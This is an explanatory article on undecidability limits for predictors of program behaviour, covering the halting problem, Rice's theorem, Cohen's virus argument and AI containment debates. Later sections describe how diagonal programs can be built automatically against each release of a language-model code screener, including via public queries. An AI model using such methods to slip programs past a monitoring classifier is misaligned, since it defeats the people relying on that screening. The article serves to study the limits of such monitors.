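# Limits of learned classifiers that predict program behaviour, including adversarial generation

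## Programs, their behaviour and the models that predict it

Program behaviour prediction means using a program's text to predict what it will do, such as whether it stops, what it prints, or whether it sends a file somewhere it should not. A *predictor* is any procedure, learned or hand-written, that reads a program's text and makes such a prediction. A *classifier* is a predictor with finitely many possible answers, such as "halts" and "runs forever", or "harmless" and "malicious".

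Programmers want these predictions for finding bugs before users do, and security teams want them for screening software they did not write. The predictions are also useful for code written by AI, which someone has to judge, often faster than a person can read it.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will halt. Automatic tools have nevertheless established that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. The two results are compatible because Turing's proof rules out only a predictor that answers correctly for every program.

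### Two short loops

A *program* is a finite text in a language whose rules determine each step the computer takes. It takes an *input*, such as a number or a file, and may produce an *output*, meaning everything that leaves the program, including printed text, saved files and data sent over a network. A program *halts*, or terminates, on an input if it stops after finitely many steps. Otherwise it runs forever, sometimes by design, as with the main loop of a web server. In the theory, there are no power cuts and memory never runs out.

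Here is a program whose halting is obvious:

```
read a positive whole number n
while n is greater than 0:
    subtract 1 from n
print "done"
```

The program halts on every input because each pass through the loop reduces n by one and the loop ends at zero. An input of a billion takes a billion passes, but we can be sure the program will halt without running it.

A small change to the loop removes that certainty:

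```
read a positive whole number n
while n is not 1:
    if n is even, replace n by n / 2
    otherwise, replace n by 3n + 1
print "done"
```

Starting from 12, the values are 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the program halts after nine passes. Starting from 27, it takes 111 passes, and the value peaks at 9,232. Because the value can rise as well as fall, the argument that the countdown halts does not apply here, and nobody has found another quantity that reliably shrinks. The Collatz conjecture, named after Lothar Collatz, who introduced the problem in 1937, is that this loop halts for every positive whole number. If there is an exception, the values starting from it must either enter a cycle that does not include 1 or grow without bound.

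The evidence for the conjecture is strong. Computers have checked every starting value up to 2^71, about 2.36 × 10^21, and all of them reach 1. A rough argument from averages also supports it, since each odd number in a sequence is typically about three quarters of the odd number before it, so sequences should drift downwards. But that argument treats the steps as independent random events, which they are not. Other conjectures in number theory have also held for every number tested in very long checks, then failed at enormous numbers.

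A September 2026 paper by Lech Mazur on ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work together on mathematics, contains a computer-checked proof of a partial result, that a fixed positive fraction of starting values reach 1 quickly. Specifically, there are constants c > 0 and X₀ such that, for every X ≥ X₀, at least cX of the positive whole numbers n below X reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) passes, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number 27 takes longer than the formula's limit of about 34 passes.

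In late October 2026 the same site still listed the full Collatz conjecture as open. The date matters more now because *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that were solved within a few months by AI or by people with heavy AI help. Announcements about Collatz also call for some caution, since Quanta Magazine noted in 2019 that unfounded amateur proofs are common online.

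### Text and behaviour

A third program reads n and prints "done" at once, with no loop. Its text differs from the countdown's and it finishes sooner, but the two programs give the same output for every input. They therefore have the same *behaviour*, meaning the table that pairs each input with its output and has a blank wherever the program runs forever. Mathematicians call such a table a partial function. The Collatz conjecture is the claim that the Collatz loop also has this behaviour. It is easy to see that the loop's text is different, but number theorists have worked for decades on whether its behaviour is.

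A *behavioural property*, also called a semantic property, is one that depends only on this table. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) gives the example of being a correct C++ syntax checker, which means returning 1 for every syntactically correct C++ program and 0 for everything else. Compilers routinely determine whether a given file is correct C++, which is a textual question. Judging whether a program is a correct checker is a behavioural question, because it concerns the program's answers on infinitely many possible files.

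A program's text can also change a great deal without changing its behaviour. A programmer can add a block that runs only if 1 equals 0 and fill it with any code. The block never runs, so the program gives the same output for every input with or without it. A learned predictor that works from the text alone has to rely on regularities that connect how programs look with what they do. Those regularities are often reliable in code that people write for ordinary purposes, but programming languages don't enforce them.

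Behaviour in this strict sense does not include running time. The loop-free program and the countdown have identical tables, but on an input of a billion, only the loop-free program halts within a thousand steps.

### Which question is the predictor answering?

Much of the disagreement about what predictors can do comes from questions that sound alike.

Valmari separates three versions of the halting problem found in the literature, which differ in the input: whether a program halts on the empty input, on its own text, or on a particular input supplied with it. No predictor can answer any of the three correctly in every case. Some benchmarks use a fourth version, whether the program halts on every input. Running the Collatz loop on 27 shows in a fraction of a second that it halts there, but whether it halts on every input is an open conjecture that no number of successful runs will settle.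 A predictor for program–input pairs can also be used for programs with an empty input, but the share of pairs it gets wrong may differ greatly from the share of programs it gets wrong once the input is fixed.

Time limits change the question even more. "Does this program halt on this input within a million steps?" always has an answer that anyone can get by running the program for a million steps, though this may take a lot of computation. Without the limit, running the program can confirm that it halts but cannot, in general, confirm that it doesn't, because a program that is still running may stop on the next step. The exception is a program that returns to an earlier configuration, with every variable and the position in the text exactly as before, because it will then repeat the same steps forever. Running a Collatz program could therefore confirm that it never halts if the sequence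 entered a new cycle, but not if the sequence grew without bound.

Valmari uses these facts to describe a predictor that simulates a program for up to 9^(9^n) steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input. It answers "yes" if the program has stopped by then, "no" if a configuration has repeated, and "I don't know" otherwise. Nobody will ever build this machine, because the limit is already about 2 × 10^77 steps when n is only 2. It is still useful as a thought experiment because it shows that the only halting programs it misses are those that run far longer than any practical length of time.

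People also confuse "always right" with "right in most cases". A question is *decidable* if a single program answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. Undecidability means only that no such program exists, so a predictor may still be right on nearly all the programs its users give it. People make the opposite mistake just as often, by treating a high test score as a result about programs in general when it covers only the programs in the test set. An *error rate* is the share of programs on which a predictor fails under a stated way of counting or sampling them, and it means little without that statement. Valmari counts all programs of a given length, most of which no person would write, while a benchmark might sample homework solutions or malware. There is no reason to expect the error rates on these three sets of programs to agree.

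Finally, deciding a question about one fixed program is different from deciding it for every program. For example, if one predictor always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", one of them is correct about whether the Collatz loop halts on every input. We do not know which, but a correct predictor exists, so the question is technically decidable. The same holds for any finite collection of programs, because some finite list contains all the right answers, even if nobody can write it down. Undecidability arises only when one procedure must handle infinitely many programs. A proof of the Collatz conjecture would therefore not make the general halting problem decidable.

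### How predictors fail

A *hard instance* for a predictor is a program on which it does not give the correct answer. Valmari calls predictors "testers" and sorts them by what happens on their hard instances.

A *three-way predictor* answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and is never wrong when it answers "yes" or "no". Tools that prove termination aim to meet this standard. A predictor that always answers "I don't know" meets it but is useless, so a tool's value depends on how rarely it gives that answer. Some predictors in the literature are one-sided and answer only "yes" or "I don't know".

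A second kind, the generic-case predictor, also never gives a wrong answer, but on hard instances it runs forever. The simplest example runs the program and reports "yes" if the program halts. It gives the right answer for every program that halts and no answer for any that does not. While it is running, the user has no way to tell whether it will eventually answer.

An approximating predictor answers yes or no, and some of its answers are false. It is a *total predictor*, meaning it always gives an answer instead of running forever.

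A three-way predictor is easy to convert into a generic-case or an approximating one. Replacing each "I don't know" with an endless loop gives a generic-case predictor with the same hard instances. Replacing it with "no" gives an approximating predictor that is right about the non-halting programs the original declined to classify and wrong about the halting ones. An approximating predictor is harder to convert back, because its false "no" answers look exactly like its true ones. Which failure does the least damage depends on the use. A security team can send an "I don't know" to a human reviewer, but a program wrongly labelled "harmless" gets through without review.

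Which instances of the halting problem are hard depends on the predictor, as Valmari argues. By Turing's theorem, any halting predictor T₁ has a hard instance I₁. A second predictor, T₂, can store the correct answer for I₁ and otherwise do whatever T₁ does. T₂ has one fewer hard instance, but by the same theorem it still has one, I₂, which is also hard for T₁. A third predictor can store that answer too, and so on without end. Every predictor therefore has infinitely many hard instances, but no instance is hard for all predictors. Patching a predictor after each mistake improves it one case at a time but always leaves infinitely many more.

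### A trained model is a program

Theorems about programs matter for machine learning because they also apply to trained models. A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and code that combines them with an input text to score every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A decoding procedure then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Once the weights and the decoding procedure (for example, "always take the token with the highest score") are fixed, they and the code form a finite text that determines what the computer does at every step, which is what a program is. This program is unusually long and training produced most of it, but the theorems apply to programs of any length and origin.

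Many systems pick tokens at random in proportion to their scores, so the same question can get different answers. They still meet the definition of a program, because the random numbers can count as a further input, and the question and those numbers together determine the output. A model that may run code before answering is also a program, as long as the code runs on a computer. The case is less clear for a service whose engineers keep retraining it on new human judgements. Each version is a program, but the series of versions depends on outside information, and a theorem about a single program covers only one version at a time.

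In practice, a model's replies have a maximum length. If we assign a default verdict to any reply that the limit cuts short, a model asked "does this program halt?" becomes a total predictor of the approximating kind. It can answer "I don't know", but that does not make it a three-way predictor, because nothing guarantees that its other answers are correct.

So every such model has infinitely many hard instances for the halting question. A larger model trained on more data will have them too, though not necessarily the same ones. How common they are among the programs people care about has to be measured. Turing's proof also depends on the fact that, because the predictor is a program, another program can contain a complete copy of it, weights included, and run that copy on any text, even the containing program's own.

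## The diagonal argument against a perfect predictor

A program that contains a copy of a predictor can run that copy on its own text and then do the opposite of whatever it predicts. Take any predictor that reads a program's text and always answers either "halts" or "runs forever", and build this program around it:

```
define predict(text):
    (the predictor's complete code, weights included)

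template = "(this whole program, with a gap where this string stands)"
me = template, with a quoted copy of template put in the gap

if predict(me) is "halts":
    loop forever
otherwise:
    stop
```

The two template lines store the program's complete text in the variable `me`, and the program then runs the predictor on that text. The program loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the predictor is wrong in both cases. This program is the *diagonal program* for that predictor. Since every total predictor has one, no total predictor is right about every program, a result known as Turing's theorem.

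Running the program does not create a paradox. Suppose the predictor is a language model that answers "runs forever" for this text. The program computes until the model gives that answer, then stops, so the model has made an ordinary mistake.

Textbooks often present the argument as a proof by contradiction. They assume a perfect predictor, use it to build a program, and derive that the program halts exactly if it doesn't. The direct version proves the same theorem by starting from an arbitrary predictor and constructing a program that it gets wrong, which also shows where to find a failure. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) uses the direct version for a closely related question.

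The name "diagonal" comes from a version of the argument in which programs take an input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) describes a program q that reads the text of a program p, runs the predictor to find out whether p halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, each cell can record whether the row's program halts on the column's text. The cells for programs run on their own text lie on the diagonal. If the predictor were perfect, q would differ from every row in that row's diagonal cell, including q's own row, which is impossible. Georg Cantor used the same device in the nineteenth century to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.

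Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this proof. Hamkins and Nenu note that the word "halt" does not appear in it and that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will print infinitely many digits. From that he derived that no machine can always determine whether another will ever print a particular symbol, such as 0. The printing question is almost the same as the halting question, because a programmer can make any program print a special symbol just before it stops, or stop as soon as it prints one. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument for halting in a 1952 book, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis, who used it in a 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still find it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because his paper supplied all the ideas the proof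 needs.

### How a program can contain its own text

A program cannot quote itself in full, because the quotation would have to contain the quotation, and so on without end. It can instead store an incomplete copy of its text and complete the copy while it runs. In the program above, the template is the whole text except for a gap where the template itself belongs. Filling the gap with a quoted copy of the template produces the whole text, because the program contains that same quoted copy at that place.

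MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11* gives an English version, in which the instruction "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes" is followed by the same nine words in quotation marks. Carrying out the instruction reproduces the whole text. The trick works in every general-purpose programming language, and Fenner mentions an 80-character C program that prints its own text.

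Kleene proved the general result, the *recursion theorem*, in the 1930s. Let A be any program that takes two inputs, a program text and something else, w. The theorem states that there is a program R which behaves, on every w, exactly as A behaves when its inputs are R's own text and w. For the diagonal program, A is the task "run the predictor on the text, then do the opposite". Fenner's proof goes as follows:

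1. Write a program F that reads the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program. The new program's instructions are: run M on M's own text, call the result r, then run A on r and w.
2. Give F its own text as input. The output is a program, R, with these instructions: run F on F's own text, call the result r, then run A on r and w.
3. Work out what r is when R runs. It is the output of F on F's own text, and by step 2 that output is R. So R finishes by running A on R's own text and w.

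When the predictor is a large language model, the diagonal program is far longer than the model can read at once, because the template construction puts two copies of the weights into the text, one in the predictor's code and one inside the template. The theorem still holds, because the predictor's code must include some rule for texts that are too long, such as reading only the beginning or returning a default verdict. The diagonal program applies the same rule and reverses the result. If programs may call the model over a network instead of containing it, the diagonal program needs only a few lines, and the model can read all of it.

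### Predicting what a program prints

The argument also applies to predicting output, with only the last step changed. Suppose a predictor takes a program's text and predicts what the program will print. The diagonal program runs the predictor on its own text and prints the predicted output followed by one extra character. Hamkins and Nenu give a version for predicting whether a program ever prints 0. Their program stops without printing 0 if the prediction is "yes", and prints 0 if the prediction is "no".

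Weaker predictions also fail. If the predictor lists a thousand possible outputs, the diagonal program prints something that isn't on the list. If the predictor only rules out one output, such as 7, the program prints that output.

Every total predictor is wrong about the output of some program that halts. A total predictor always returns an answer, so its diagonal program runs it, prints something other than the predicted output, and halts. A predictor that runs the program it is given and reports the output is right about every program that halts, but it is not total. Given its own diagonal program, it runs that program, which runs the predictor, and so on forever, so the predictor never answers and the program never prints anything.

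### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises, and the result changes if any of them fails.

The diagonal argument assumes that the predictor is computable. A complete table of right answers exists, since every program either halts or doesn't. The theorem shows only that no program can reproduce the whole table. Computer scientists argued over this distinction in 1965, after Christopher Strachey published a short diagonal proof in *The Computer Journal* and concluded that the function T, which gives the right answer for every program, cannot exist. As the blogger egdaylight recounts, H.G. ApSimon replied that T exists by definition, and that Strachey had assumed without saying so that his diagonal routine was a program. The routine uses T, so it is a program only if T is computable.

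A predictor can store part of the table, such as the right answers for all programs up to a certain length. Its diagonal program then has to be longer than that limit, and it is, because it contains the stored answers.

The argument assumes that the predictor always answers. If the predictor runs forever on the diagonal program's text, the diagonal program waits forever and the predictor has given no wrong answer. A predictor that is never wrong must run forever on this text unless it can answer "I don't know". Anyone who is sure that the predictor is never wrong can therefore deduce that the diagonal program runs forever, although the predictor cannot give that answer.

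A predictor can recognise its own diagonal program, because the recursion theorem gives it access to its own text and it can check whether the program in front of it contains a copy. But treating that program as a special case doesn't help while the only permitted answers are "halts" and "runs forever", since the program will do the opposite of whichever answer it gets.

The diagonal argument assumes that the programs in question can contain or call the predictor. Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff, in *Generalizations of Rice's Theorem, Applicable to Executable and Non-Executable Formalisms*, describe a case where this assumption fails. They start with a small language without loops, in which programs can store text, compare it and choose between branches, and every program halts. They then add one statement, `div`, which makes a program run forever if execution reaches it.

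Halting in the enlarged language is decidable. A decider can put `v = "YES"` at the start of a program, replace every `div` with `v = "NO"`, and run the altered program, which must finish because nothing in it can run forever. The final value of `v` is the answer. The diagonal argument still proves that no program in the small language can decide halting for that language, but a program in a stronger language can, because the small language is too weak to express that program.

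Ordinary languages such as Python are not weak in this way. Cutting off a program's network access stops it from calling a predictor elsewhere, but the program can still contain one.

The diagonal argument assumes that running time is unlimited. The diagonal program needs more time than the predictor, because it has to finish running the predictor before it can do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a predictor determines whether a program halts within n steps by running it for n steps. A diagonal program that runs this predictor on itself will use more than n steps before it gets an answer. The predictor's answer that the program does not halt within n steps will therefore be correct, whatever the program does next.

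### Random, retrained and secret predictors

A randomized predictor will sometimes be right about a program that would always defeat a deterministic one, but a diagonal program can still keep it from being right more than half the time. Suppose the predictor uses k random bits. The program runs it on all 2^k possible bit strings and does the opposite of the most common answer, or picks either behaviour if there is a tie. When a language model gives its verdict as a single token, the program can get the probability of each verdict from the model's scores instead of counting.

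There is also a cheaper method, which makes the diagonal program itself random. It runs the predictor once, with its own random bits, and reverses the answer. If the predictor answers "halts" with probability p, the program halts with probability 1 − p. A separate prediction, made with independent random bits, is then right with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is at most one half, with equality only when p = 1/2, so the predictor does no better than a fair coin.

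Retraining a model after a failure may well correct its answer for the old diagonal program. That program contains the old weights, so its behaviour doesn't change when the developers release a new version. But the new version has its own diagonal program. Fenner proves that a single program can read any task A and write out the matching program R from the recursion theorem. An attacker could use the same tool on each release of the model to generate automatically the diagonal program that defeats it.

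Automatic retraining does not avoid the problem either. A service could train itself on a million newly generated examples each time someone submits a program, and only then answer. But its example generator, training code and starting weights together form one program, so a diagonal program can contain all of it, carry out the same training and then do the opposite of what the service predicts.

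Secret weights make the diagonal program hard to write. The weights are a list of numbers, so a program that contains them and defeats the predictor exists, but someone who doesn't know the numbers has no practical way to write it. The programmer doesn't need the weights if the model takes queries from the public and a program can send one while it runs. A company that keeps the weights private and also blocks queries from the programs it screens has some protection against this attack, but its predictor is still wrong about infinitely many programs.

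### Hehner's objection

Eric Hehner argues in *Problems with the Halting Problem* that the usual proof exposes a fault in the definition of halting rather than a limit on computation. He replaces the predictor with h, the mathematical function that gives the right answers, and replaces programs with specifications, which describe behaviour that a computer may be unable to carry out. Let d be the specification "if h(d) is true, loop forever; otherwise stop". If h(d) is true, then d describes looping, so h(d) should be false. If h(d) is false, then d describes stopping, so h(d) should be true.

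The contradiction arises without assuming that h is computable. Hehner concludes that the inconsistency in the usual proof was there before computability was assumed, so it is a mistake to attribute it to that assumption. He compares it with Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves exactly those men in town who do not shave themselves. This description is inconsistent if it applies to the barber himself, but that does not mean shaving is incomputable.

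*The Halting Paradox* (Stoddart, 2019) uses three programs to argue that the specification of a halting test H is inconsistent. Skip halts, Loop runs forever, and S runs H on S, looping if the result is true and stopping if it is false. A table of correct results for H must contain "true" for Skip and "false" for Loop, but neither value works for S. Stoddart concludes that there is no well-defined task that programs fail to perform.

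The standard reply is that d and S need closer inspection. In *Halting Still Standing*, Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff (2010) find that Hehner's argument tacitly assumes that the equation defining d has a solution. The equation x = x + 1, for example, has no solution among the numbers, but this reveals no fault in addition. The assumption causes no trouble in the original proof, because a text that runs an existing program is always a program. Hehner recalls in *History of my Problems with the Halting Problem* (2013) that he refereed their paper and recommended accepting it, though he thought it left some difficulties unresolved.

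The same reply applies to Stoddart's example. The behaviour of S is not settled until someone supplies an actual program for H. If that program returns "false" for S, then S halts and the correct entry in the table is "true". If it returns "true", S loops and the correct entry is "false". If it never returns, S runs forever and the correct entry is again "false". In each case the table is complete and consistent, and H fails to reproduce it. Stoddart gets a blank entry only by requiring in advance that H match the table.

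Hehner also considers the direct proof, which makes no such requirement, and objects that its arbitrary predictor could be an oracle, an imaginary device that gives right answers without computing them. But adding an oracle to a language creates new programs that can use it, and an oracle that is right about whether every program in the old language halts will be wrong about some of the new ones. No oracle can be right about all the programs in the extended language.

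Hehner later took a different position. *Objective and Subjective Specifications* (Hehner, 2018) discusses the question "Can Carol correctly answer 'no' to this question?" Carol cannot answer it correctly, but Dave can, by saying "no". Hehner suggests that halting may be similar. A program in language L cannot determine halting for all L-programs, but perhaps a program in another language, M, could if L-programs could not call it.

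Hehner acknowledges that almost all computer scientists would answer that a programmer can translate the M-program into L, where a diagonal program can contain it. He doubts that the translation must give the same verdicts, since the question refers to a particular language, but he calls his own reason for preferring the other view weak.

The translation argument seems decisive. An interpreter written in L can reproduce every step that the M-program takes on a given text, and so reproduce its verdict. If the M-program checks which language or computer it is running on, the interpreter can supply the original value. Hehner's proposal does work for the small language with `div`, which cannot contain an interpreter for a stronger language, but his examples, Pascal and Python, can contain one.

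### Repairing failures

Valmari's patching argument, in which each predictor stores the right answer for a program on which the previous one failed, also applies to diagonal programs. Let T₁ be a total predictor and D₁ its diagonal program. A patched predictor, T₂, can safely store the right answer for D₁, because D₁ still contains T₁ and reverses T₁'s answer. But T₂ fails on its own diagonal program, D₂.

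Diagonal programs also show directly that T₁ has infinitely many hard instances. Adding a comment to D₁ changes the text that T₁ reads. If the template includes the comment, the new program does the opposite of T₁'s answer for the new text. There are infinitely many possible comments, and so infinitely many such programs.

A single rule can correct the infinitely many failures in this family. When a text is D₁ with any comment added, the improved predictor runs T₁ on it and returns the opposite answer. But the improved predictor has its own diagonal program, and it fails on that program's infinitely many commented versions.

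A series of predictors can eventually give the right answer for every program. Let version n run a program for n steps, answer "halts" if it has stopped by then, and answer "runs forever" otherwise. Versions 1 to 4,999 are wrong about a program that halts after 5,000 steps, and every later version is right. All versions are right about a program that never halts. So only finitely many versions are wrong about any particular program, although version n is wrong about the infinitely many programs that halt after more than n steps. However, a user who sees "runs forever" has no general way to tell whether a later version will change the answer.

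## Reductions and Rice's theorem: the same limit for other properties

A predictor that only answers whether a program will ever print "hello" cannot be right about every program either. The proof needs no new diagonal program, because anyone who had a predictor that was always right could use it to decide halting.

Take any program P and any input w, and write this program, Q:

```
simulate P on input w, hiding anything P prints
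print "hello"
```

If P halts on w, the simulation ends and Q prints "hello". If P runs forever on w, Q never reaches its second line. Q hides P's output because P might otherwise print "hello" itself and then run forever. So Q prints "hello" exactly if P halts on w. Writing Q is quick even if P would run for a billion years, because it only requires copying P and w into a template. Running a perfect "hello" predictor on Q would therefore reveal whether P halts on w, for every P and w, which Turing's theorem rules out.

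A *reduction* is a method like this one, which turns every case of one problem into a case of another, so that solving the second would solve the first. To prove that a new problem is undecidable, we have to turn halting questions into cases of the new problem. A reduction in the other direction isn't enough. For example, we can turn the question "is n even?" into a halting question by writing a program that halts if n is even and loops otherwise, but that doesn't make even numbers hard to recognise.

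Reductions also turn errors in predicting halting into errors in predicting other properties. Let T be any total "hello" predictor. Building Q from P and w and giving it to T yields a prediction of whether P halts on w. Any total halting predictor is wrong for some P and w, so T is wrong about the Q built from them.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in the early 1950s that the same method works for almost every question about program behaviour. A property is behavioural if it depends only on a program's table of inputs and outputs. Rice's theorem is that if at least one program has a behavioural property and at least one lacks it, no program can correctly decide from the text of every program it is given, in finite time, whether the given program has the property.

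The theorem excludes only *trivial* properties, those that all programs have or none do. A predictor can decide these by always giving the same answer.

The proof builds a program much like the one that prints "hello":

1. Let N be a program that runs forever on every input, so that its table is entirely blank. Suppose for now that N lacks X.
2. Some program has X. Choose one and call it Y.
3. Given any P and w, write a program Q that takes an input x, simulates P on w, discards the result, and then runs Y on x.
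4. If P halts on w, Q goes on to do whatever Y does on every x. Its table is the same as Y's, so Q has X.
5. If P runs forever on w, Q never reaches Y. Its table is blank, like N's, so Q lacks X.
6. A program that decided X would therefore decide halting, which is impossible.
7. If N has X, choose a Y that lacks it. Now Q has X exactly if P does not halt on w, so reversing the answers would decide halting.

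Steps 4 and 5 rely on X being a behavioural property. Q and Y have different text but the same table, so either both have X or neither does.

For any total predictor of X, a diagonal argument also constructs a program that the predictor misclassifies. The construction uses one program that has X and one that doesn't. The diagonal program runs the predictor on its own text. If the answer is "has X", it then behaves like the program without X, and otherwise it behaves like the program with X.

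Computers have checked proofs of the theorem. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives one in the proof assistant Rocq that avoids both self-reference and the separate cases for N. The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No program can do this for every equation.

### Three examples

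The proof applies directly to Valmari's example of a behavioural property, being a correct C++ syntax checker. N never answers, so it is not a correct checker, and Y can be any checker that works. Q simulates P on w, then passes the file to Y. The text of Q contains a complete, correct syntax checker, but a reviewer cannot tell whether Q works without knowing whether P halts on w.

Two programs are equivalent if they have the same table. No predictor can decide equivalence for every pair, even if one of the two is always a program that prints 0 for every input. Having the same table as that program is a non-trivial behavioural property, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

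Running two programs on the same input can show that they differ, if they print different things. But if one has answered and the other is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the second will eventually give the same answer. So no procedure can confirm every case of equivalence or every case of difference.

Rice's theorem does not quite cover "ever deletes a file", because a program that deletes a file and then runs forever has the same blank table as one that runs forever and does nothing. The reduction still works if Q simulates P on w without letting the simulation touch any real files, and then deletes one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a general version for visible actions. This version replaces the table with a record of what a program visibly does on each input, including during runs that never end. Every non-trivial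 property of these records is undecidable.

Watching a program run can confirm that it deletes a file, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that never deletes one, that it never will. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action, such as deleting a file, if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which the November 2026 paper describes as open, is that no such number exists. There is none below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any practical test, but only a proof of the conjecture would show that it never deletes anything.

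### What the theorem does not cover

Rice's theorem does not apply to textual properties, such as whether a program is shorter than a hundred lines or contains a loop. A predictor can check either of these by reading the source code.

Rice's theorem does not apply to questions with a fixed time limit either, since running the program for that long settles them. Even whether a program deletes a file within a million steps on any input is decidable, because it can read at most a million symbols in that time, so the number of cases to check is enormous but finite.

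Nor does the theorem prevent anyone from finding the right answer for a single given program, sometimes with a proof.

Restricting the programming language can also make a property decidable. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes type systems as trading flexibility for this kind of guarantee. Type systems are the rules many languages use to control which operations can apply to which data. A type checker may reject a program that adds a number to a piece of text, even if that line would never run. Rejecting some harmless programs allows the checker to always give an answer.

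Finally, the theorem allows predictors that err in only one direction. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, often work this way. Suppose a language can delete files only through one instruction. A tool that warns about every program containing that instruction never misses a deletion, but it raises a false alarm if the instruction is in a block that never runs.

Better tools raise fewer false alarms, but any tool that never wrongly clears a program must fail to clear infinitely many harmless ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a harmless program for any tool of this kind. The program searches for evidence that would make the tool clear it, and takes the forbidden action if it finds any. Since the tool never wrongly clears a program, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever without doing harm and the tool never clears it.

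Adding a learned model does not remove this limit. Suppose a model suggests inputs on which a program might delete a file, and a checker runs the program on each for a set number of steps. Any deletion the checker finds is certain. If it finds none before the model runs out of suggestions, the system answers "never deletes". Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Π₁ marks claims about every case, Σ₁ claims that some case exists), prove that a system of this kind wrongly answers "never deletes" infinitely often, however good the model is. If there were only finitely many wrong answers, another program could store the corrections and decide the question. A better model will find more deletions, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that the program never deletes a file.

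### Cohen's virus argument

In the 1980s Fred Cohen applied the diagonal argument to computer viruses, programs that spread by inserting copies of themselves into other programs. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) presented theoretical results on the limits of defending against them. *Cure of Computer Viruses*, on Cohen's website, gives the argument as a short program named `contradictory-virus`.

Let D be any procedure that reads a program and decides whether it is a virus. The contradictory virus is a program that runs D on itself. If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can identify viruses from their text without error.

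The argument requires that running D does not itself infect anything, since otherwise the program would spread regardless of D's answer. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar condition in a general result about AI systems as predictors. The result covers any non-trivial behavioural property, including harmful behaviour, provided that calling the AI system does not automatically give the calling program that property.

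Cohen's argument rules out only a detector with no false positives and no false negatives. Flagging every program that can modify another program would catch every virus, but it would also flag many installers and software updaters. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, accepts the theoretical limit and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

### From harmful programs to harmful AI

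Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend the argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They define a function Harm(R, D), which determines whether a program R will harm people when it receives the input D, the state of the world. Containing an AI means running it only when the answer is no. Their argument has five steps:

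1. No program can decide, for every program T and input I, whether T halts on I.
2. Let HaltHarm be a program that runs T on I in isolation and then performs an operation that harms people. It does harm exactly if T halts on I.
3. So no program can compute Harm for every R and D.
4. A superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and its programming language must include at least one harmful operation.
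5. So no program can determine whether a superintelligent machine will do harm, and containment is incomputable.

The first three steps are correct if harm can be defined precisely. They are the "hello" reduction with a different last line. But the conclusion does not follow from step 4. A machine could simulate any program it receives and display the result, while its own code never performs the harmful operation. This machine meets both conditions, because it can simulate every program and its language includes the operation, but the correct value of Harm is "no" for every input.

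Web browsers rely on the same distinction. They run code from any page a user visits, and their designers cannot predict what all of it will do. They instead design the browser to block that code from deleting the user's files, which works as long as the browser has no exploitable bugs.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues that it is a mistake to apply a result about arbitrary programs to the particular program that a designer writes. It points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. It adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, but warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when those consequences are predictable in principle.

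To avoid the undecidability result, the designer must choose a particular program whose harmful actions do not depend on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. HaltHarm is a particular program, but no predictor can determine for every input whether it will do harm. Someone who must judge whatever programs other people submit cannot make that choice, so the result applies to them fully.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling, and that a superintelligence would need a general-purpose language and the whole world as its input. But it is still possible to prove things about a particular program written in a general-purpose language. Any useful superintelligence may well be too complex to verify, but that would be an engineering limit, which the halting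 problem does not establish.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from undecidability to the stronger conclusion that misalignment (a failure to act in line with human values) is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. This doesn't follow either, because things can have a property even when there is no general test for it. Many programs halt, for example, even though halting is undecidable.

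### Building from proved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to have the property, without the need to classify the rest.

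Their simplest example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers halts. They then assume a *judge*, a program that reads an input and the network's output and accepts or rejects the output. If inputs are L bits long, a computer could in principle check all 2^L of them. Even for 1,000-bit inputs, that is about 10^301 checks.

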